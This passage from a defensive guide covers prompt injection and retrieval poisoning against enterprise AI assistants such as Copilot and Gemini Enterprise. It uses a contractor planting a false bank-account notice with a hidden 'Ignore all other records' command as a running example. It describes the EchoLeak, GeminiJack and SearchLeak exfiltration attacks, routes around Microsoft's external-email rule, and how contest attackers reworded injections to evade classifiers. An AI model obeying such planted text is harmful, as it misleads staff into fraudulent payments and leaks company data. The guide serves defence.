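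Copilot then leaves external messages out of its grounding data, summaries and citations. This is stricter than the DLP rule for sensitivity labels, under which a blocked item can still appear in the citations. An employee who asks about an excluded message sees a notice that a policy has restricted some content. The message stays in the mailbox, and Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) confirms that the external-email rule doesn't affect delivery, retention or eDiscovery, so an investigator can still find a poisoned email after Copilot has stopped using it.

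According to Microsoft's roadmap entry (2026), the rule also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building assistants, and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry doesn't mention agents published elsewhere.

The rule applies to old mail as well as new. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test with a message from Google about "Google Payments". With the rule on, Copilot could no longer find the message, although it was still in the inbox. Old messages are worth excluding because an attacker may have sent a poisoned email months before anyone turned on the rule.

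But excluding old mail takes time. Microsoft's four-hour limit for policy changes covers only the delivery of the new settings. Existing messages also need processing before they become unavailable, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages* warns that such policies may take days to start working. itelio's *Faster policy sync (2 hours to 30 minutes)* reproduces a Microsoft notice about faster delivery of DLP settings, but this presumably doesn't speed up the processing of old messages. The rule may therefore not contain a newly discovered malicious email the same day.

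### A year in preview

Microsoft announced the rule on 5 May 2026 and scheduled a public preview for June. It originally planned general availability for late July to late August 2026. On 17 July it delayed the start of general availability to late January 2027, and on 6 November it delayed it again to early June 2027, with completion by the end of that month, so the preview will last about a year. Office 365 for IT Pros called the long preview unusual and guessed that Microsoft wanted to measure the rule's effect and fix minor flaws.

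Microsoft had planned something similar a year earlier. Ferreira's *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* reproduces an April 2025 roadmap entry for a setting that would let administrators decide which emails Copilot could summarize. The setting was meant to provide "deterministic protection" against injections from unfamiliar domains, using a fixed rule instead of a classifier's estimate, and to show users which emails the policy had excluded. Microsoft scheduled the preview for May 2025 and the release for June, the month EchoLeak became public.

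Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced whether it released or cancelled that setting. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the EchoLeak patches introduced options to restrict external communications, which might refer to it. But when an administrator asked on Microsoft's community forum in August 2025 how to keep Copilot away from all external mail, Kidd_Ip (2025) suggested a workaround based on sensitivity labels, not the promised setting. If the setting was available by then, it was not well known.

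The workaround automatically gives every message from an external sender a label that denies Copilot the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. Copilot acts with the employee's own rights, so a label without VIEW would presumably also stop the employee from reading the email. A company that doesn't want to use a preview feature could try an unencrypted label and name it in a DLP policy, so that employees could still read their mail.

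### How outside text becomes internal

Because the rule checks who sent an email rather than who wrote its text, an outsider's text can return to Copilot's results once an employee copies it. Much outside text also never arrives by email. The table compares the common routes with Microsoft's documentation.

| Route | Does the rule exclude the text? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An employee forwards an outsider's email or quotes it in a reply | No | Inferred: the new sender's domain is internal |
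| An employee pastes it into a document or chat | No | Inferred: the condition applies only to email |
| An employee saves an attachment to SharePoint or OneDrive | No | Documented: Copilot keeps using files there |
| An employee uploads a file with a question | No | Documented: DLP can't scan uploaded files |
| A guest edits a SharePoint file | No | Inferred: SharePoint stays available, whoever edits the file |
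| An outsider posts in a shared Teams channel | Probably not | Inferred: the condition applies only to email |
| A customer fills in a form whose responses go into a SharePoint workbook | No | Inferred: the workbook is an internal file |
| A customer writes in a connected system, such as a help desk | Probably not | Inferred: the condition applies only to email |
| Copilot finds a false statement on the web | No | Documented: the DLP rule for web searches checks the question, not the results |
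| An attacker sends mail from an employee's account | No | Inferred: the sender's domain is internal |
| An outsider sends a calendar invitation | Unclear | The documentation for this rule doesn't say |

Replies probably let in the most outside text, because many mail programs include the original message below the answer. If the clerk replies to a false notice from a supplier's address, the reply is an internal email that contains the notice, and a copy stays in the clerk's Sent Items folder. The early 2026 fault showed that Copilot reads that folder. The rule should therefore work well against unopened emails, such as those in EchoLeak and ReLeak, but less well against a message convincing enough for someone to answer.

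A company can test in its own tenant whether quoted text gets past the rule. The administrator sends a message about an invented supplier from a private address and waits until Copilot can no longer find it. A colleague then replies with the original text quoted below and asks Copilot about the supplier again in a new chat. If the answer includes details from the original message, the quoted text has got past the rule.

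The sender check also has a weakness with services that send mail on the company's behalf. If an outside survey firm sends customers' answers from an address on the company's domain, Copilot would presumably count those messages as internal, whatever the customers had written. Forged addresses may also be a problem. Microsoft doesn't specify which of a message's sender addresses the rule checks, but its DLP rules for ordinary mail check the message headers, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. If the Copilot rule does the same, an outsider could make a message look internal by forging a header that gets past the mail filters.

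Web results need a different control. Microsoft has a DLP action that keeps company data from the search provider by stopping Copilot from searching the web, but only when the employee's question contains sensitive information such as a card number. The clerk's question about where to pay a supplier contains nothing sensitive, so the action would not stop a search that returns a fraudulent page.

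Some attacks on Copilot don't involve retrieved text. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack by researchers at the security company Varonis that starts when the victim clicks a link. The link's address contains the instructions for Copilot, so excluding external mail from the grounding data would not have stopped the attack, even if the link had arrived by email. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

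Other controls cover some of these routes. The administrator can withdraw guests' editing rights on widely read sites, store form responses where few people can read them, and keep supplier attachments in a library with the "Unverified" default label. If outsiders can write to a connected system, the administrator has to decide whether Copilot needs access to it. Pasted text is the hardest to control, because its new location and author don't show that it came from outside.

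### Why the contractor's file passes

When the clerk asks where to send the supplier's payment, Copilot excludes external emails in the clerk's mailbox but still searches SharePoint, where it finds the contractor's notice. Although the contractor works for an outside company, the notice isn't excluded because the rule covers only email and the notice is a Word file.

The contractor could also have emailed the notice to the clerk. Copilot would not exclude a message from the contractor's company account, because its domain is one of the tenant's accepted domains. It would exclude the same message if it came from the contractor's private address or own firm's address. That protection would last until an employee forwarded the message or quoted it in a reply.

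The rule could make the contractor's file more persuasive, for the same reason that hiding the supplier register could. If the real supplier emails monthly statements showing its genuine account number, the rule stops Copilot from using them to contradict the notice. The administrator should therefore make sure Copilot can reach the register before turning on the rule for accounts payable.

### Costs and a staged rollout

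The main objection to the rule, reported in Office 365 for IT Pros, is that partners and other outsiders send too much valuable information to do without. A buyer who asks Copilot which suppliers have confirmed their delivery dates would get an incomplete answer or none. The rule also hides old mail, so the same question can produce a different answer from one day to the next.

The documentation describes no exception for trusted partners. Microsoft lets up to five tenants form a multi-tenant organization to share trust, but Office 365 for IT Pros points out that the rule still treats mail between them as external. If the example company had a subsidiary with its own tenant, Copilot would ignore the subsidiary's messages as it would any other external mail.

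These drawbacks affect some users more than others, so it makes sense to introduce the rule by group. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting it to executives using administrative units, which divide a tenant's accounts into separately managed sets. But Microsoft states that DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units. Asböck writes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the administrator can instead choose which internal users the policy covers in the policy itself.

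The next table divides the example company's 4,000 employees and their 40,000 daily questions into groups. The figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own by asking a few people in each group to keep a list for a week.

| Group | Employees | Daily questions | Questions that need external mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT administrators | 60 | 600 | 30 |
| Executives and their assistants | 40 | 400 | 80 |
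| Accounts payable | 30 | 300 | 90 |
| Sales, purchasing and customer support | 600 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Everyone else | 3,270 | 32,700 | 1,300 |

If the company exempts sales, purchasing and customer support, the rule covers 85 percent of employees but affects only 1,500 of the 3,900 questions that need external mail. Those 1,500 are about 4 percent of the questions from the people it covers. Those employees can still search their mail in Outlook and read it themselves.

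The rollout could go as follows:

1. The administrator runs the policy in simulation mode, which Microsoft supports for this type of policy, and reviews which messages it would affect. Mail from subsidiaries and from services that staff rely on deserves particular attention.
2. A few IT administrators turn on the rule for their own accounts. They test it with one old and one new message from outside, and repeat the test for several days, until Copilot can find neither.
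3. The administrator adds the remaining IT administrators, the executives and accounts payable. Attackers have the most to gain from these groups, because their members can reach sensitive data or make payments.
4. After two weeks without serious complaints, the administrator adds everyone else except sales, purchasing and customer support.
5. Those three teams decide with the administrator whether any of their members could do without external mail in Copilot.

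Before each stage, the help desk should tell the new group that Copilot will stop using external mail, including old messages. Otherwise, employees may think Copilot is faulty when it leaves out an email, or assume that an answer covers their whole mailbox.

The rule is worth keeping even for accounts payable, the hardest case, where 30 percent of questions in this example need external mail. A clerk may reasonably want Copilot to find a supplier's query about an unpaid invoice, but looking for the email without it takes only minutes. Paying into the wrong bank account can lose the company far more than that time is worth, and the account number should come from the supplier register anyway.

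The ReLeak dates are a reason for even a cautious company to turn on the rule during the preview, at least for the groups in the third step, rather than wait for general availability in June 2027. The preview was already available by late July, but Microsoft didn't fix the last of those flaws until mid-November. A customer who had turned on the rule would not have needed the fix to keep the attackers' emails out of Copilot.

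The exempt teams receive the most mail from strangers, so exempting them leaves a gap. If Copilot takes a false price from an outsider's email while drafting an offer, the saved offer can spread that price, as Bob's report would have spread Eve's figures, even to people whose own external mail Copilot ignores. The administrator can reduce this risk by letting only team members read the team's drafts site and having someone check each offer before it leaves that site.

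## Controlling what enters self-built and third-party indexes

The rule against external email applies only to Microsoft's assistant. If the clerk asks ChatGPT Enterprise the payment question, the rule has no effect, even if ChatGPT is connected to the same mailbox and SharePoint sites. The administrator has to set up the exclusions again with whatever controls the other vendor offers. An organization that builds its own assistant has to create such controls itself.

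### Live lookup and synchronized copies

Other vendors' assistants reach company files through connectors, programs that sign in to a service such as SharePoint and fetch content from it. A live connector searches the original service each time someone asks a question. Microsoft and Google call this federated access. A synchronized connector copies the content into the vendor's index in advance, and the assistant searches the copy.

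With live lookup, a poisoned file can reach answers as soon as SharePoint's search finds it, but a correction in SharePoint also takes effect quickly. With a copy, both have to wait for the next scheduled sync. Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, offers both methods for SharePoint. According to Google Cloud, it by default runs an incremental sync of copied content every three hours, which picks up new and changed items but not deletions. Deleted items disappear only with a full sync, which a customer can schedule as rarely as once a week. On those settings, the contractor's notice could enter the index within about three hours and stay there for up to a week after someone deleted it from SharePoint.

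Incremental syncs also leave out identity data, which records who belongs to which group. If the administrator removes the clerk from a group that can read the contractor's site, Gemini may keep showing the clerk the notice until the next identity sync. Google offers real-time sync for SharePoint documents, but it doesn't cover identity data either. Customers can schedule identity syncs as often as every 30 minutes.

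Live lookup is the safer choice against poisoning, but Google warns that search quality may be lower because the content isn't in its index. If a live search misses the old invoices that show the supplier's real account, the model has less evidence against the false notice.

OpenAI no longer offers customers administrator-managed sync, which it retired on 16 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. ChatGPT now looks up SharePoint, Google Drive and Teams content live. A year earlier, Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) had criticized copying files to OpenAI because customers risked losing control of them.

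### What the vendors' settings exclude

The table lists the exclusions in OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* and in Google's setup guides, including Google Cloud's *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store* and *Add filters to a Google Drive data store*.

| Assistant and source | What an administrator can exclude |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, SharePoint | Chosen site collections (a site with its subsites) and chosen sensitivity labels |
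| ChatGPT, Google Drive | Whole shared drives, or everyone's personal drives; no single folders or files |
| ChatGPT, Teams | Chosen teams, or teams with chosen labels; no private or group chats |
| ChatGPT, Outlook | Emails with chosen labels; no check of labels inside attachments |
| Gemini Enterprise, SharePoint (live) | Chosen sites, libraries and folders |
| Gemini Enterprise, Google Drive | Chosen folders; search can also be limited by shared drive |

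These settings select content by location or label. Neither vendor lists a setting that excludes text by author, so neither has a counterpart to Microsoft's rule for external email. A ChatGPT customer could come close by having its mail system automatically label every outside message and then excluding that label from the Outlook connection. Outside text can also enter ChatGPT through SharePoint. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* explains how an employee with guest access to another organization's tenant can connect to that organization's SharePoint, where the employer doesn't control who edits the files.

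OpenAI and Google both offer an allow list of SharePoint sites, a feature Microsoft is withdrawing from Copilot. OpenAI enforces its list itself, in addition to the user's Microsoft permissions. Google lets the administrator either include or exclude the listed sites. Including them suits the example company better because new sites then stay out by default.

Google Cloud's OneDrive connection also returns SharePoint files by default, because Microsoft's interface supplies both. If an administrator excludes the contractor's site only from the SharePoint connection, the notice could still arrive through OneDrive. Google Cloud's *Add filters to a Microsoft OneDrive data store* describes a path filter that excludes all SharePoint sites from the OneDrive connection. The guide also warns that each update has to repeat the existing filters. Excluding a new site without repeating the earlier entries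 could bring the earlier sites back into answers.

A Microsoft white paper dated 18 May 2026 compares Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, and recommends Copilot. A Microsoft DLP policy blocked Copilot from processing a labeled file, but the three competitors processed it. That result is credible but unsurprising, since the policy was written for Copilot. It doesn't show that the competitors lack label controls, because OpenAI has its own list of excluded labels. The example company's "Unverified" label can work in ChatGPT if the administrator adds it to that list.

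Other results in the same comparison favor SharePoint's own settings. On a site with Restricted Content Discovery, none of the four assistants could find a file unless the user had recently used it, in which case all four could, although ChatGPT needed several prompts. Microsoft has since announced the end of that exemption for Copilot, but a customer should check whether the change also applies to other assistants. Restricted Access Control kept ChatGPT and Gemini from reaching a file when the user was outside the allowed groups, but Claude reported that the file existed and summarized it from search metadata. If such metadata included the false account number, restricting access to the site might not keep the number from the clerk.

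The testers gave each assistant a link to a particular file and asked for a summary, whereas the clerk would never ask for the contractor's notice by name. Most of the comparison therefore measures access to a known file rather than the chance that a search brings up an unknown one. The testing also took place before OpenAI's sync ended. A customer of any of these products, or of Amazon's, can get better evidence by repeating the "Project Bunny" check in its own tenant, with one invented fact in a permitted location and another in an excluded one.

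Vendors of dedicated workplace search also use labels to control which files their indexes hold. Atlassian removes files with a blocked label from its Rovo search immediately and purges them from the index at the next full scan. Glean doesn't index files with labels on a blocklist, but customers have to ask Glean to set up the list.

### GeminiJack and Google's response

The administrator first decides which sources to connect, and that choice can matter more than any filter. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, published its report on GeminiJack, the attack through a shared Google Doc, on 8 December 2025. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* describes how Gemini Enterprise retrieved the attacker's document when an employee made an ordinary request, such as "show me our budgets", and followed the hidden instructions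 in it. Gemini then searched the company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs and sent the findings out in a disguised image request, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak. A calendar invitation or an email could carry the instructions equally well.

Noma's researchers stress that the administrator chooses the sources during setup and that Gemini can then use them for every question, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports. Connecting Gmail therefore lets strangers put text in front of the model, and it gives the model a mailbox to search if a poisoned document tells it to. A company could leave Gmail and Calendar out of the assistant that answers general questions and limit that assistant's Drive search to a few reviewed folders. This would presumably keep out a Doc shared by an outsider, which a list of excluded folders would not.

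Google's setup guide tells administrators to keep documents in a drive that the company's domain owns, or to make a user in the domain their owner, so that Gemini can access them. This requirement is a poor security filter, because GeminiJack used a shared document, and an employee who copies an outsider's text owns the copy.

According to SC Media, Noma reported the flaw in June 2025 and had resolved it with Google by November. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and the related product Vertex AI Search work. Noma says Google hasn't disclosed the technical details, so customers can't judge which similar attacks the change prevents. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the press report it assessed describes no actual breach.

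Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that detecting such attacks requires inspecting everything that feeds the model. The recommendation suits Noma's business, but it is technically sound. An organization with its own index can place a check between the search and the model, which a Gemini customer can't do because Google runs both.

### An intake gate

An intake gate is a set of checks that a document has to pass before its text enters the index. It works from provenance fields, a record of where each passage came from. One of them is a content hash, a short string that a program calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of an account number gives a different one. For the contractor's notice, the record might look like this:

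| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Contractor's account | Shows who introduced the passage |
| Source | Project site, file name, version 1 | Leads back to the original |
| Written by an outsider | Yes | Triggers a review |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 | Shows when the text arrived |
| Content hash | 9f2c… | Reveals later changes |
| Status | Held | Keeps the passage out of answers |

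The gate could work as follows:

1. The software takes the author and time from SharePoint's records. It ignores the author's name inside the Word file, because whoever creates a file can type any name there.
2. It splits the document into passages and calculates a hash for each.
3. It compares the hashes with those of the document's last approved version. Unchanged passages keep their approval and their original author.
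4. It holds new passages that come from outsiders, appear on widely read sites or concern subjects such as payments. An injection classifier such as Prompt Shields can also run at this point.
5. Someone other than the author approves or rejects what the software has held. Until then, the assistant uses the last approved version.
6. The software stores the approved passages with their fields and keeps the old ones, with the dates when they were in use, so that staff can restore them or see what the index held on a given day.

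The third step should compare passages only within the same document. "Please pay into the account ending 4471" has the same hash whichever supplier the notice is about, so if the software accepted passages approved in any document, an attacker could put a genuine sentence under another supplier's name.

The approver can't tell from the contractor's notice alone whether its claim is true, so they need a way to check it. Calling the supplier would expose a false claim, provided the number comes from the existing register and not from the notice.

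Reviewing every file would take too much time. Suppose the example company adds or changes 2,000 files a day and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 people. If the rules in the fourth step hold only 100 of those files for review, the work takes five hours. The other 1,900 files enter the index unread, so the company has to base the rules on how much damage a false answer could do.

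### Filtering when someone asks

The search can use the provenance fields again when the clerk asks a question. Besides checking the clerk's permissions, it can require that a passage has the status "approved". For questions about bank details, it can also require that the passage comes from the supplier register.

The software should apply these filters before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten best matches first and then discards six held passages, the model receives only four passages instead of ten approved ones.

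A company can do some of this without building its own index. Microsoft says its Retrieval API, which lets a customer's own application fetch passages from Microsoft 365, can filter files by author, last editor, time of last change, sensitivity label and path. An application could, for example, ignore files changed within the past day. In the 2024 tests on Copilot, Eve's override took effect in minutes. A day's delay would give staff a chance to notice such a file, but it would also delay genuine corrections.

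These SharePoint fields describe whole files, and the last-editor field holds only one name. If the contractor changes an account number and a colleague then corrects a typing error, the field will name the colleague, and a filter on it would pass the file. The passage hashes in a self-built index avoid this problem because the altered sentence stays attributed to the contractor. For data fed to Microsoft 365 through a Copilot connector, the filter can use any field that the connector's designer has made searchable, which could include an approval status from the company's own gate.

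### Answering from each passage separately

False text will sometimes get through because an approver makes a mistake or an attacker uses a trusted account. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a method called RobustRAG, which limits the effect of such text by keeping retrieved passages separate. Eve's override worked because Copilot gave the model all the passages together.

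RobustRAG first asks the model to answer the question from each passage alone, or to say that the passage contains no answer, and then combines the results. For a short answer such as an account number, the software can count how many passages gave each answer. For longer answers, it can collect the keywords that occur in enough of the separate answers and have the model write a reply from them, or it can combine the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word across the separate passages. Because the model reads each passage in a separate call, a command in a poisoned passage to ignore all other documents cannot affect the answers drawn from those documents.

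Suppose the clerk's question brings up ten passages. Without an attack, eight give the supplier's real account number and two give none. Each poisoned passage replaces one that gives the real number. The last column shows a stricter rule, under which the assistant answers only if at least six passages agree.

| Poisoned passages | Votes for real account | Votes for false account | Most votes wins | Six votes required |
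|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | Real | Real |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Real | Real |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Real | No answer |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie | No answer |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | False | No answer |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | False | False |

With one poisoned passage, the true answer wins by seven votes to one. The simple count fails at four, even though most of the passages are still genuine, because two of the genuine ones produce no vote. With six, the false answer wins under either rule. Each replacement removes a vote from the true answer and can add one to the false answer. If the true answer leads by *m* votes before the attack, it is safe against *p* replacements only while *m* is greater than 2*p*. Here *m* is 8, so the limit is three replacements.

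This kind of reasoning makes the defense "certifiable," meaning that for some questions it proves the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, up to a set number of passages. On RealtimeQA, a set of current news questions, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack and had this guarantee for 38 percent. Ordinary RAG scored 69 percent and had no guarantee. Across the paper's tests, RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. The experiments used public datasets and models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, so a company should expect different figures with its own documents.

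One person can place six passages in the search results, using either one long file or six short ones. To prevent this, the search can use the author field from the intake gate to return no more than one passage per author for each question. The contractor then has only one passage in the results, and passages by other people fill the remaining places. The limit is less effective if colleagues have copied the false number into their own files, as Bob did with Eve's figures, because each copy has a different author.

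Voting also favors old information. If the supplier really changes its bank, seven old invoices outvote the first genuine notice, and the assistant keeps giving the closed account until enough new documents accumulate. For facts that change and have an official record, checking that record is better than any vote.

Questions that combine several documents are another weak point. If the clerk asks for the total of three invoices and each is in a different passage, no single passage contains the answer. A successor, *PRA-RAG* (2026), works with small groups of passages instead. In its standard test, it retrieves eight texts, draws several groups of three, and combines the groups' numerical representations rather than counting written answers. A group can hold related facts together, but a poisoned text affects every group that includes it. Eight texts form 56 possible groups of three. One poisoned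 text affects 21 of them, or 38 percent, and two affect 36, or 64 percent. The standard test poisons only one of the eight texts (20 percent, rounded down), so success there would be little evidence that the method withstands heavier attacks.

The separate answers require ten model calls instead of one. The example company's 40,000 daily questions would need 400,000 calls, plus 40,000 more if the model writes up each combined answer. The amount of text the model reads grows much less, because it reads each passage once either way. If a passage has 200 words and the question with its instructions has 150, the ten calls total 3,500 words, compared with 2,150 for one ordinary call. The calls can run at the same time, so the clerk need not wait ten times as long. The company could limit the method to accounts payable, whose 300 daily questions would need 3,000 calls.

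## Injection classifiers such as Prompt Shields

An injection classifier checks text for commands before the model reads it, so that the assistant can drop the text or ignore the commands. Separate model calls, by contrast, keep a command in one passage from affecting the answers drawn from the others, but the model still reads the command. Developers train the classifier on examples of attacks and harmless text. It can run on the user's question, on the passages the search retrieves, or on new text before it enters the index.

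### Prompt Shields in Azure

Microsoft offers its classifier, Prompt Shields, to companies that build their own assistants on Azure, its cloud platform. The assistant sends the user's question and a list of documents, such as retrieved passages, as plain text. According to Microsoft, it gets back one true-or-false value for the question and one for each document. These values don't show which sentence looked like an attack or how confident the classifier was.

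With this direct method, the developer writes the code that handles a "true" result. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has this handling built in. The developer chooses which kind of attack to look for, whether to scan user input, tool responses or both, and whether to block or annotate. In annotate mode, a flagged request still goes ahead. The result records `detected` as true and `filtered` as false, so this mode gives no protection if the developer never reads the results.

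To reduce false alarms, Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotating, or exempting trusted sources from the scan. Exempting sources is risky for a shared index because most developers would count the company's own SharePoint, which holds the contractor's file, as trusted.

The same documentation lists the kinds of document attack that the classifier recognizes. One is "manipulated content", which covers commands to falsify, hide or push particular information. Eve's order not to cite any other memo would fit that category. Other kinds include commands to steal data, block a function or defraud the user. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the company trained and tested its models in Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Quality may vary in other languages, so a company that works in Dutch or Polish should test the classifier on its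 own text first. Microsoft also warns that Prompt Shields can miss attacks and flag legitimate text.

### Copilot's own classifier

Microsoft runs a classifier for cross-prompt injection inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and customers don't switch on Prompt Shields themselves. Microsoft says Copilot ignores the instructions that the classifier finds in grounding data, but it is unclear whether Copilot also ignores the rest of the passage. If it ignores only the instructions, a false account number in the next sentence could still reach the clerk. Microsoft doesn't describe any setting for customers to change the classifier's sensitivity, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

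Customers can see some of the detections. Microsoft's security product, Defender, raises an alert when an injection attempt comes from a risky user, network address or session, and these alerts cover commands hidden in SharePoint files. The contractor's ordinary account might not count as risky, so the classifier could catch a command in the contractor's file without raising an alert. Security staff could still find the event by searching the logs for the XPIADetected field. Both the alerts and the search need Defender for Cloud Apps with its Office connector turned on.

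An empty list of detections can mean that nobody attacked or that the classifier missed every attack. An administrator can check that the logging works by saving a file that contains a harmless command, such as "end every answer with" an invented word, and then asking Copilot about the file's subject. If the word appears in the answer, Copilot followed the command. If it doesn't, the log should show whether the classifier flagged the file. One file is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

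### Screening email on arrival

Microsoft's mail-security product, Defender for Office 365, can check email for prompt injection before it reaches a mailbox. The feature entered public preview in July 2026, with general availability scheduled for early October. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), the product treats messages it flags for injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before an assistant can process them. The check is on by default for customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. Administrators can report false alarms and make exceptions through an allow list.

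Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out a licensing gap for shared mailboxes. Copilot can read one on behalf of anyone with delegated access, so a shared mailbox that receives outside mail should have a Plan 2 license too. If the 30 people in accounts payable at the example company share one address for supplier invoices, that mailbox would be the first to license.

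Office 365 for IT Pros notes that, unlike this check, the rule that excludes external email from Copilot works without Plan 2 and covers messages that have already arrived. But the rule also excludes every harmless external message, while the Defender check leaves ordinary outside mail available. The check therefore suits the sales, purchasing and support teams that the example company exempted from the rule.

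### Spotlighting

Microsoft combines classifiers with spotlighting, a way of marking retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The tags that Reddy and Gujral suggested for outside text are a simple form of it. Microsoft describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the contractor's hidden line would begin "Ignore^all^other^records".
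- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code that the model can read, such as base64.

In each version, as with Reddy and Gujral's tags, the protection depends on the model following an instruction not to obey the marked text.

Foundry offers spotlighting as a preview feature that is off by default. It encodes documents in base64, which needs four characters for every three in the original. This raises the cost of each request and can push a long document over the size limit. Microsoft says that, as a side effect, the assistant sometimes tells users a document was in base64. The company also says it uses spotlighting in its own products but doesn't specify which version, if any, Copilot applies to SharePoint passages.

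Spotlighting is meant only to stop a model from following commands in the marked text. A model that obeys the marks perfectly would still use the contractor's account number as information, because that is how the developer wants it to use the text.

### Tests with ready-made attacks

Few outsiders have tested Microsoft's classifier. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Palit and Woods at the University of Edinburgh compared seven security tools on about 500 prompts of their own, three quarters of them malicious. Azure Prompt Shield detected 36 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the harmless prompts. When the researchers added each application's standing instructions to the prompt, detection rose to 48 percent, with a similar rate of false alarms. On Deepset's public collection of 662 prompts, Prompt Shield detected 39 percent of the attacks and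 flagged no harmless prompts.

These results are weak evidence of how well the classifier works on retrieved documents in 2026. Most of the attacks were prompts a user would type, the researchers chose the tools in August 2024, and Microsoft has updated the classifier since. The study is still a useful warning that a low false-alarm rate doesn't prove a classifier is good, because one that rarely flags anything also misses many attacks.

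In the largest recent comparison, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers that anyone can download, though not Prompt Shields. Liu used three public benchmarks. AgentDojo imitates an assistant that handles mail, calendars and bank accounts, τ-bench imitates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted commands. To compare the classifiers fairly, Liu adjusted each one until it flagged 1 percent of the harmless text in a benchmark, then counted the attacks it caught. The last column shows false alarms at each classifier's original setting.

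| Classifier | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | False alarms on clean AgentDojo text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 29.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 72% | 15% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0.0% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA texts. It caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. It also gave a tool's harmless message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text similar in form to its training examples, and that training on an attack's wording doesn't help if the surrounding text is new.

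BIPIA is probably the closest of the three benchmarks to a shared index, since it uses emails and tables. No classifier except PIGuard caught more than 57 percent of its attacks. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose also poorly predicted the rates on other text. One classifier flagged 1 percent of business emails but 30 percent of the AgentDojo texts, so a company has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own passages. Removing formatting before the scan can help, and it cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate on software documentation from 25 to 6 percent. Liu had an AI assistant write the code and draft the paper, which is a reason for some caution, but others can rerun the public code.

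Changing the threshold may not recover the missed attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that three open classifiers missed between 22 and 97 percent of the commands planted in documents and gave those wrong answers high confidence scores. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 1 percent of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, but 69 percent of the planted commands that tried to redirect the model to another task. The hardest case is a politely worded instruction inside an ordinary document, which is what an attacker inside a company would write.

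### Attackers who adapt

Benchmarks replay old attacks, but a real attacker can reword one that fails. Microsoft helped run a public contest that let attackers do this. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the target, a simulated email assistant with several defenses, including Prompt Shield. Over two phases, 839 people sent 461,640 emails that tried to make the assistant send a message without the user's permission. They knew which defenses were in place and learned after each attempt how far it got.

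The researchers later ran the classifier on all the emails that had made the assistant call its sending function correctly or nearly correctly. At a setting that caused no false alarms on their synthetic harmless mail, two versions of the classifier caught 60 and 68 percent of the attacks from the first phase, but only 43 and 49 percent from the second, in which contestants faced stronger defenses. Abdelnabi and colleagues call production text classifiers the weakest defense in the contest, a credible judgment given that their team includes Microsoft employees.

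A general language model instructed to look for injections did much better, catching 99 percent in the first phase and 97 percent in the second. Teams that got past the text classifier needed 89 attempts on average, while those that got past this "judge" model needed 506, although a few slow teams raised both averages. Combining the defenses helped most. At the level where contestants had to steal a figure from another email and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ran the assistant, 60 percent of the teams that tried beat the text classifier alone and 53 percent beat spotlighting alone, but only 17 percent beat all the defenses together.

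The contest results also suggest that hiding a command from detection makes it less likely to work. In the first phase, the assistant called the sending function for 19 percent of the emails that a defense detected, but for only 4 percent of those that went undetected. Fewer than 1 percent of all attempts succeeded from start to finish. Poisoning an answer is easier than what the contestants had to do, because the attacker only needs to change the answer, not make the assistant call a function with exact details.

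With a company account and a Copilot license, the contractor could practice by saving a file, asking Copilot the clerk's question and checking whether the answer changes. Eighty-nine attempts would take a few days, but they would leave 89 records in the company's logs, which the contestants didn't have to worry about.

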